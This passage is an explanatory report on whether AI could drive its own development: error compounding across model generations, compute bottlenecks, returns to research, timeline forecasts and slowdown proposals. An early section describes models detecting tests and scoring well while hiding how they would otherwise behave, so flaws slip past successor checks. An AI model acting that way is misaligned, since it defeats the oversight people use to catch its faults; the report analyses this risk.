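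0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951 and 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.606.

After 50 generations about 5% has gone wrong, and after 500 nearly 40%.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6. At that pace, 50 generations would take more than eight years and about 12 would fit in before the end of 2028, though automated research could make generations much shorter. After 12 generations, a technique that is 99.9% accurate per generation would leave 98.8% intact, while one that is 99% accurate would leave 88.6%. Nobody can measure a model's behaviour precisely enough to tell which accuracy figure is right.

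Clark's calculation assumes that nothing ever repairs an error. Suppose instead that after each generation a check finds and fixes a third of everything that is wrong, including inherited errors. (The third is borrowed from Anthropic's code reviewer and is only an illustration.) If e is the share that is wrong, then

new e = ⅔ × (e + 0.001 × (1 − e)).

The total error settles at about 0.2%, whether there are 50 generations or 5,000. Even a check that fixed only 1% of the errors each time would hold the total at about 9%. Errors compound without limit only when nothing corrects them, and companies test every model before releasing it.

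But the repaired version also makes a doubtful assumption, that every error is equally likely to be found. Suppose a tenth of new errors are of a kind that the check can never detect. Those errors would accumulate as in Clark's example, but ten times more slowly, and the tests would never show them. After 500 generations they would have affected about 5% of the model's behaviour, the same loss as after 50 generations with no checking.

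Checking might also get worse over time. Clark points out that models can already tell when someone is testing them, and that a model might learn to score well while hiding how it would otherwise behave. If each new model checks the next one, an error that makes it a worse checker lets more errors through, so checking gets worse at an increasing rate. Anthropic describes a future in which rare misalignment becomes more frequent but less understood as models build their successors. A company could guard against this by having people, or an older model whose faults it knows well, do some of the checking, but they would then be checking a system more capable than they are.

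## Why automating most tasks may not speed up progress in proportion

How soon each generation of AI models follows the last depends on how much automation speeds up research. A company that hands nine-tenths of its research to AI won't necessarily work ten times as fast. The last tenth may take as long as before, experiments still need chips, and good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists and AI researchers have built simple mathematical models of these effects, which rely on poor data but show which quantities affect the speed of progress.

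### The work that stays slow

Amdahl's law comes from computing, where it gives the gain from making only part of a program faster:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the original time that goes to the faster part, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a 100-hour research project consists of 80 hours of coding and running experiments and 20 hours of reviewing code and deciding what to do next. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times as fast, they take 8 hours and the whole project takes 28, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the coding and experiments instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, so the project could be at most 5 times as fast.

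Anthropic cites Amdahl's law to explain why human code review has become a bottleneck there. Its staff also have far more new ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. Such a bottleneck can get worse as AI produces more. If the extra code in the example doubled the 20 hours of review and decisions, the project would take 48 hours and be only about twice as fast as before. Automated review helps, but the work people still do by hand then limits the overall speed.

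Under Amdahl's law, if AI can do a share p of the work, the speedup is at most 1 ÷ (1 − p). That limit is 5 times when AI can do 80% of the work, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%, so automating the last few per cent matters far more than automating the first half. Anthropic describes a future in which people still set directions and judge results, but 100-person companies do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people. The work left to people could then be at most 1% of the original work, or 0.1% in the more extreme case. If it were 5%, the limit would be 20 times.

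The law assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work. In practice, a team might do more of what has become cheap and less of what is still slow, for example by running five experiments instead of spending a day choosing the best one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. The ceiling becomes

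(1 ÷ (1 − p))^(1/(1 − σ)).

If σ is 0, no kind of work can replace any other, and the formula gives Amdahl's ceiling. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61, which raises the ceiling for 80% automation from 5 times the original speed to about 62 times. That estimate comes from a model of automation in the whole economy, and Tadepalli considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible. Amdahl's law therefore explains well why a company might speed up less than expected, but its exact ceiling for AI research is unreliable.

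### Chips for experiments

AI could do all the thinking in a research project and still have to wait for experiments to finish. The square-root model in the discussion of researchers' speed assumed that labour and experiment compute can replace each other moderately well. A more general version, with equal weights, is

pace of progress = (½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

L is research labour, whether from people or AI, and K is experiment compute. Both start at 1. σ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other.

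If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/K). Ten times the labour on the same chips gives 2 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or about 1.8 times the pace. Even unlimited labour would only double the pace, because 1/L cannot fall below zero. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square-root model, which has no ceiling.

| Elasticity (σ) | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
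|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No ceiling |

The choice of elasticity changes the answer by a factor of less than three for a tenfold increase in labour, but by a factor of more than 150 for a thousandfold increase. Evidence from companies that use AI moderately can therefore be consistent with all these elasticities, which leaves the long-run outcome very uncertain.

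Davidson (2025) defends the possibility of very fast progress in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, but calls the compute bottleneck the best objection to it. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in other industries imply that AI research could reach at most about 2 to 100 times its current pace. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit AI research to about five times.

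Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. AI researchers can also test an idea on a smaller model or stop a bad experiment early, which has no equivalent in a washing machine factory. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible. But nobody has worked with unlimited help, so researchers could easily underestimate how often they would be waiting for chips.

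#### Two estimates from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to staff. An elasticity of 2 means that a company uses 2% more compute per employee when the relative price of compute falls by 1%.

Their first analysis, which counted all research compute equally, gave an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, unlimited AI labour could speed up research without limit, even on a fixed number of chips.

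The second analysis measured research compute by how many experiments it could support at close to the size of the largest models. The largest training runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to the cost of staff, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more large experiments.

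The data are too weak to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. The headcounts include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu's only source for research compute was one news report about OpenAI in 2024, so they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

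The proportion of a third is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may define training differently, and a constant error would not affect the elasticity. But if the proportion changed over the decade, both of Whitfill and Wu's results could be wrong.

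Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, or at least ask managers how much faster they would go if each were doubled. Ho and Whitfill also argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise.

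#### Cheaper experiments

Better methods could ease the bottleneck by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power to train, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Davidson therefore argues that it is wrong to treat the number of experiments as fixed. A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the newest models, which keep growing.

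Davidson answers that the world's capacity to run such experiments has shrunk over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, but weaker evidence about any one company, since the leading developers also greatly increased their own computing budgets.

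Small experiments may also miss what matters at large scale. Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 depended on scale. New methods might therefore soon stop helping a company with a fixed number of chips. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have looked for methods suited to large models because they expected to have more chips. If so, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might look for and find different methods.

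Training time could also be a bottleneck. If training a model takes three months, a company can train at most four generations in a row each year, however good its researchers are. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that efficiency gains could progressively shorten training runs. That would ease the bottleneck, but the company could not use the same gains to train larger models.

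### When each improvement pays for the next

Whether Good's loop speeds up depends on two opposing effects. A more efficient AI system needs less computing power for the same work, so the company can run more copies of it on the same chips. But each improvement tends to take more research than the last.

Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI system that does all the research and writes one paper a month. After two papers, its efficiency doubles, so two copies fit on the same chips and together write two papers a month. Each further doubling in efficiency doubles the number of copies again. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before in the first case below, and one and a half times as many in the second.

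| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress fades: papers needed | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Time taken | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Progress accelerates: papers needed | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Time taken | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates in the second because the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. The doubling times in the second case add up to eight months, at which point progress in the model becomes infinite. In reality, physical limits would eventually stop it, but nobody knows how far away they are.

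Economists summarise the contest with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If AI does all the research on fixed chips,

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1).

When r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If the first takes a month and r is 0.7, the next three take 41, 55 and 74 days. If r is 3 instead, they take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. An r just above 1 makes little difference at first. With an r of 1.07, each doubling is about 4% shorter than the last, so the eleventh still takes 19 days.

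If r is fixed below 1, progress can't keep accelerating, but it can still be very fast for a while. In the example where r is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought's rough guess is that this is similar to the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems, including gains from new chips.

#### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be roughly tripling each year, which gives an r of 1. Tadepalli's figure is for the efficiency of running models rather than training them, because running efficiency determines how many AI researchers can run on the same chips. The table also includes Tadepalli's summary of Ho and Whitfill's estimates.

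| Source | What improved | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, from Epoch AI's analysis | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Forethought, from Epoch AI's analysis | Computer chess | 0.8 | n/a |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training language models | About 1 | n/a |
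| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1, so the table doesn't settle the main question. The result depends heavily on how researchers measure efficiency. Tadepalli's main source is the falling price of running open models, adjusted for better hardware, which implies that efficiency rises 3.2-fold a year. That source alone would give an r of about 1.4. Counting only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale would give an r of about 0.1.

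Research effort is also hard to measure. Tadepalli measures it by the number of staff, but companies have also added experiment compute and AI labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has grown faster than headcount, r is lower than these estimates.

#### Is the loop strong enough now?

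Even full automation would not guarantee Good's intelligence explosion, Cunningham and colleagues argue, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could stop progress from accelerating. They also ask whether the present loop, with people still in it, could sustain an acceleration without more staff or chips. Their condition is

r × (rise in research effort per capability point) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1.

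Cunningham and colleagues estimate that models gain about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for every 2.7-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency. If r is 1, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it from Opus 4.7 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's effect on productivity was still unclear. Even if the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's March poll were accurate and came entirely from those 16 points, the gain would be only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the loop was probably not yet strong enough but seemed to be getting stronger.

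Later reports could change the answer. The uplift that Anthropic's staff reported tripled between March and November. Taken at face value, that rise would meet the 15% threshold if the company's models gained no more than seven or eight points over those months. But researchers' uplift also overstates the gain in total research effort, because being more productive doesn't give them more chips.

Tadepalli finds that an explosion in AI progress requires two kinds of improvement. AI has to become cheaper to run, or the number of AIs doing research stops growing. It also has to take over more kinds of work, or the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. The return on each kind of improvement must be above 1, and Tadepalli puts the first at 1.07 and the second at 3.45.

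Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since it reflects the spread of weak historical data. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of cases, so better data on the cost of running frontier models would be especially useful. The model leaves out experiment compute, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held.

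Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year, without new hardware and despite compute bottlenecks. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Both estimates depend on judgements about the same uncertain quantities.

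### Why new evidence doesn't easily settle the dispute

Most participants in the July 2025 Georgetown workshop expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or a plateau much earlier. Toner and colleagues attribute the disagreement to four views of how automation works. In the first, each improvement makes the next easier, and progress accelerates sharply. In the second, AI takes over more of the work, but the returns are too low to sustain progress. The third is Amdahl's law. In the fourth, the "expanding pie", automating some tasks keeps revealing new ones that only people can do, so research may go very fast, but people remain central to it.

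Each side can explain evidence that seems to favour the other. When AI agents were bad at using a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that someone would soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, people who expect fast progress see the start of a feedback loop, while people who expect slow progress suspect that the automated tasks were the easiest to describe and check.

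METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before has the same problem. The speedup could be the early stage of a feedback loop. But under Amdahl's law, research would also go 1.9 times as fast if AI did 47% of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged. The speedup could also be a one-time gain in a few areas, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They give the example of kernels that already run at 50% of their maximum efficiency. AI can make these at most twice as fast, however good it gets at writing them.

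Two kinds of evidence would help more than a single measurement of speed. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones. If they do, that would support the "expanding pie" view. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies test how far labour can replace experiment compute. But even a careful test at today's level of automation might miss a bottleneck that appears only when AI labour has grown a thousandfold.

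### Fast progress and AI control are separate questions

AI could run its own development without progress accelerating explosively. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute is 0.5, and a company replaces all its researchers with AI systems that choose the experiments, run them and judge the results. Research would go at most twice as fast on the same chips, even though people no longer controlled it. The company might still make the change to save money. In the *TasteVal* experiments, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

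In Tadepalli's model, however, progress can accelerate without limit even though AI never takes over the last human tasks, as those tasks make up a shrinking share of the work. If they included choosing goals and approving results, people would formally stay in charge.

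## Forecasts of when AI could run its own development

Economic models show what the pace of research depends on, but not when AI will be able to do the research. People who forecast that date mostly extend trends in what AI can do, then adjust the result using their judgement. Their forecasts range from early 2027 to 2040, partly because they disagree and partly because they are forecasting different events.

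The AI Futures Project mainly forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz forecasts the same event in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved his forecast much earlier in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind argued for later dates in a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). A sceptic published a forecast in a 2025 blog post, *My AI Predictions for 2027*.

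| Forecaster | Made | Event | Probability or date | Main basis | Claim it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Autumn 2025 | An automated AI researcher, under human supervision | March 2028 | Company target | AI does most of the work while people supervise |
| *My AI Predictions for 2027* | 2025 | AI fully automates AI research | Not by the end of 2027 | Personal judgement | AI actually does all the work |
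| Clark | May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor by itself | 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | Public benchmarks and experiments | AI could build its successor unaided |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | METR's assessment of Anthropic, several trends and a simulation | AI could build its successor unaided |
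| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Judgement, after reading the forecasts of others | AI could build its successor unaided |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best people at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months | Progress in mathematics | AI could build its successor unaided |
| Erdil, from Patel | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Doubts about the feedback loop | None directly; it concerns what follows automation |

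None of these forecasters gives a date for AI having the authority to set its own goals and approve its own results. Mowshowitz lists six meanings of "timelines", one of which is the time until people are "functionally out of the loop" in AI R&D. But his probability is for a different item on the list, a system that could take over the research.

OpenAI's date is a target, and a company can set a target that it has only a modest chance of meeting. If OpenAI defines the automated researcher as loosely as it defined its research intern, it could announce success in March 2028 while people still choose the problems and step in when the agents get stuck. Even a strict definition would leave people supervising, so meeting the target wouldn't show that AI oversees its own improvement.

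### Clark's argument

Clark bases his forecast on public evidence, although he co-founded Anthropic and presumably knows more than he can publish. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. AI can write nearly any program, and people can trust it with tasks that would take a person tens of hours.
2. It is increasingly good at tasks central to AI development, such as fine-tuning and writing kernels.
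3. One AI system can manage others, so teams of agents can take on larger projects.
4. AI can therefore automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it.
5. AI research is mostly engineering, so even an uncreative AI could keep improving itself, though more slowly than one with new ideas.
6. Companies with the goal of automating AI R&D have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend. One startup, Recursive Superintelligence, raised $500 million for it.

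"Trust" is too strong a word in the first step, because agents fail half the time on tasks as long as the time horizon Clark cites. As late as November, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks. The evidence for AI managers is also thin. Clark points out that products such as Claude Code let one agent direct several others, which shows that companies find this useful, but not that an agent could run a research team for months.

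Most of the uncertainty is in the fifth step. Clark thought full automation was less likely in 2027 because AI had not yet shown much creativity. He wrote before AI solved several famous problems in mathematics, so by his own reasoning the 30% should now be higher. People chose those problems, though, so how much higher depends on whether the creativity AI lacked was in solving hard problems or in choosing them.

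The two probabilities also imply a third. If Clark gives 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, then in the 70% of cases where nothing has happened by the first date, the chance that it happens during 2028 is

(0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.70 ≈ 43%.

On Clark's view, therefore, if no AI capable of building its successor has appeared by January 2028, there is still a serious chance that one will appear that year, but it is more likely than not that none will.

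Unusually, Clark says what he would conclude if his forecast fails. If it hasn't come true by the end of 2028, he thinks "some fundamental deficiency" in the current technology will have come to light, and people will have to invent something new. That seems too strong, because a shortage of chips or a deliberate slowdown could cause a miss even if the technology had no such flaw. It may also be hard to tell whether the forecast came true, because Clark predicts only that a system "could plausibly" build its successor, and the company that owns the system may prefer not to try.

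Clark also thinks a model could train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two of his essay, at least as a proof of concept with a model well behind the frontier. This prediction is easier to check than the larger forecast because small models cost little to train, so many groups could attempt it. If none has succeeded by the middle of 2028, that would be good evidence against the larger forecast, and chip shortages would be a weak explanation for the failure.

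### Extending the time horizon to 2028

The simplest forecasting method is to assume that METR's time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time).

Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026, 32 months before December 2028. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would double eight times by then and reach 16 × 256 ≈ 4,100 hours, or about two years of full-time work. If it doubled every seven months, the average since 2019, it would reach about 380 hours, or nine to ten weeks of full-time work.

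METR's newer suite of tasks allows an update, starting from about 40 hours in November 2026 and adding the recent doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports:

| Doubling time | December 2027 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 490 hours (12 weeks) | 4,900 hours (2½ working years) |
| 4 months | 380 hours (9½ weeks) | 3,000 hours (1½ working years) |
| 7 months | 145 hours (under 4 weeks) | 475 hours (12 weeks) |

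The new starting point changes little. The doubling time matters far more, because it makes a tenfold difference by the end of 2028.

The fast rate might not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January 2026 update, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable part of companies' computing budgets. A company can multiply the computing power it uses for reinforcement learning many times while that is a small share of its budget, but not once it is most of the budget. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

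#### Why a two-year task is not a laboratory

An agent with a horizon of two working years would still fail half the time on projects of that length. Research managers can tolerate failed projects only if they discover the failure before a project has used two years' worth of computing power.

Companies' own work also seems much harder for agents than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with the lengths of tasks agents complete inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

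A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed the same and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, agents would be able to do real tasks of any given length about 18 months later than the chart suggests. Work that the chart predicts for the end of 2027 would arrive in mid-2029. Naam finds that the gap grew between June and October, which would make the delay longer. However, companies estimate task lengths differently from METR, which may account for some of the gap.

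Running a laboratory also depends on work that can't be checked against known answers. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind, according to Newsroom America. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI system checking its successor would have to do something close to designing a good test, so the models' failure at test design is more relevant to self-oversight than another doubling of the horizon would be.

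Even for ordinary research, a longer horizon doesn't translate directly into faster progress. METR explained in January 2026 that estimating the speedup requires knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and writing code by hand. If checking fills most of a researcher's day, a tenfold increase in horizon may have little effect until people can safely stop checking.

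The horizon can also understate what AI can do. Patel notes that an AI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Measured by human time, that task was far longer than a week. AI research might contain similar problems, where agents with a modest average horizon suddenly do years of work. Extrapolating average performance can't show which problems those would be.

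### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The group's computer model simulates many possible futures. It estimates how much effective compute (training compute and better algorithms combined) an AI would need to reach a given milestone, then projects when companies will reach that amount. In the simulations, progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

The hard part is deciding how much effective compute is needed. The original version's threshold was an "automated coder", meaning that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group guessed what time horizon this would require and calculated the effective compute from that. Lifland and colleagues later wrote that this approach had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree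 about whether the horizon's growth should accelerate.

In August 2026 the group switched to uplift as its preferred measure. An uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing, so the group tracks uplift minus 1 and estimates how quickly that quantity doubles. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in March and 12 in November. By those figures, the quantity rose from 3 to 11 in eight months, doubling about every 4.3 months. If a company needed an uplift of 100 before it could do without its engineers, the trend would reach that level around the end of 2027. If it needed 1,000, the date would be spring 2029. This method too depends on a threshold that nobody has measured.

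#### What changed in November

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and he expected it sooner than his colleagues did. By 10 November, all the contributors to the group's new forecast thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

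| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation index | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability point on uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of the feedback loop by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
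| Keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The dates agree fairly well but are not independent, because most of the methods rely on evidence from Anthropic, either through METR or from the company's own figures. If Anthropic's progress owed less to AI than METR thinks, several of the dates would change together. At the low end of METR's range, where overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, AI's contribution would be a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.24, well below the 1.7 that surprised the group.

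The automation index also can't show how quickly work becomes fully autonomous, because Anthropic rated none of its work that way in August. Work moved quickly from close direction to light supervision, but the move to no supervision might take much longer.

The most striking date, February 2027, is also the least reliable. The group ran its existing model and kept only the simulations in which AI's contribution to the speed of progress matched METR's findings. The February date therefore comes from a small set of simulations that were very unlikely under the model. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May makes the date later, because it implies that the speedup grew more slowly than in most of those simulations.

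Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been wrong but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. A miss this large is a reason to change the forecast dates, but also to trust the model less. Widening the range of dates would reflect that lower trust better than shifting the whole range to 2027.

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that more computing power for experiments probably caused part of Anthropic's acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but training and experiments are separate uses of chips. If Tadepalli is right, the 1.7 figure is too high and the forecast dates are too early.

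Tadepalli also objects that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. An AI could be superhuman at research but still need data from other fields to match experts in law or medicine. This is a good objection to the forecast about white-collar work, but it doesn't affect the forecast of when AI could run its own development.

### Mathematics, and the dispute over the feedback loop

Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. In November, he wrote that AI would match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had spent three months debating the question and watching AI's progress in mathematics.

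Critics of the mathematical results point out that AI mostly solves problems instead of posing them. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a hundred solved problems. AI companies mainly want to know whether a method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they don't need a theory of why it works. Trying thousands of combinations of known ideas would therefore be valuable in AI research, even though it would be tedious as mathematics.

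Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did, because several of the ideas it combines had already been published. An AI that had read everything and never got tired might have combined them sooner.

The argument is persuasive about finding improvements, but it leaves out the computing power needed to test them near the frontier. The transformer's importance was also easier to recognise after people had spent years making it larger. An AI that proposed it among ten thousand other designs would still have needed a way to choose which one to test at scale.

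Readers also objected that AI does far less in their own jobs than such forecasts suggest. Patel agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models can't automate white-collar work in general, because they lack basic abilities to learn on the job. His forecast therefore depends on AI research being unusually suitable for automation, so slow progress in ordinary offices is only weak evidence against it.

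Erdil doubts that AI systems working with a fixed supply of chips would improve one another fast enough to produce something like ten years of progress in six months. He gives this a 10% to 20% chance. Kokotajlo gives an over 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. He also thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will have fully automated AI research in 2027, though he says it could be 2028 or 2029.

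Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, compared with Kokotajlo's 2027. These dates don't necessarily conflict over AI research, because Erdil could accept that AI will do nearly all of it by 2028 and still expect the rest of the economy to take much longer, if the feedback loop is weak. His low probability therefore doesn't mean he expects people to still run AI research in 2029. By the end of 2027, he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

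Some forecasts go further than Kokotajlo's. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). AI that powerful could presumably run its own development, so his estimate for that by the end of 2027 should be at least a third, on the same condition.

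### How much deliberate slowdowns change the dates

The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues and by Christiano both assume that companies keep developing AI as fast as they can. An overall forecast also has to account for a possible slowdown. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 55% without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule it out. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 55% = 44%, which makes it less likely than not.

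Small slowdowns have already happened. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer in response to a security problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He also promised that the company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

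The AI Futures Project estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Two other researchers used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). A third proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would have auditors verify how companies use their chips and would cap the share used to make models more capable.

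| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| One pre-training run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher; 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | 2 months to a superhuman AI researcher; 3½–5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
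| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

A six-week delay shrinks to two or three days because researchers and agents keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the model that starts training in January benefits from them. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but even a week would hardly matter.

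A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that recursive self-improvement might take another six generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would delay that by 84 days if research stopped completely during each one. The real delay would be shorter because research would continue with the previous model, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind.

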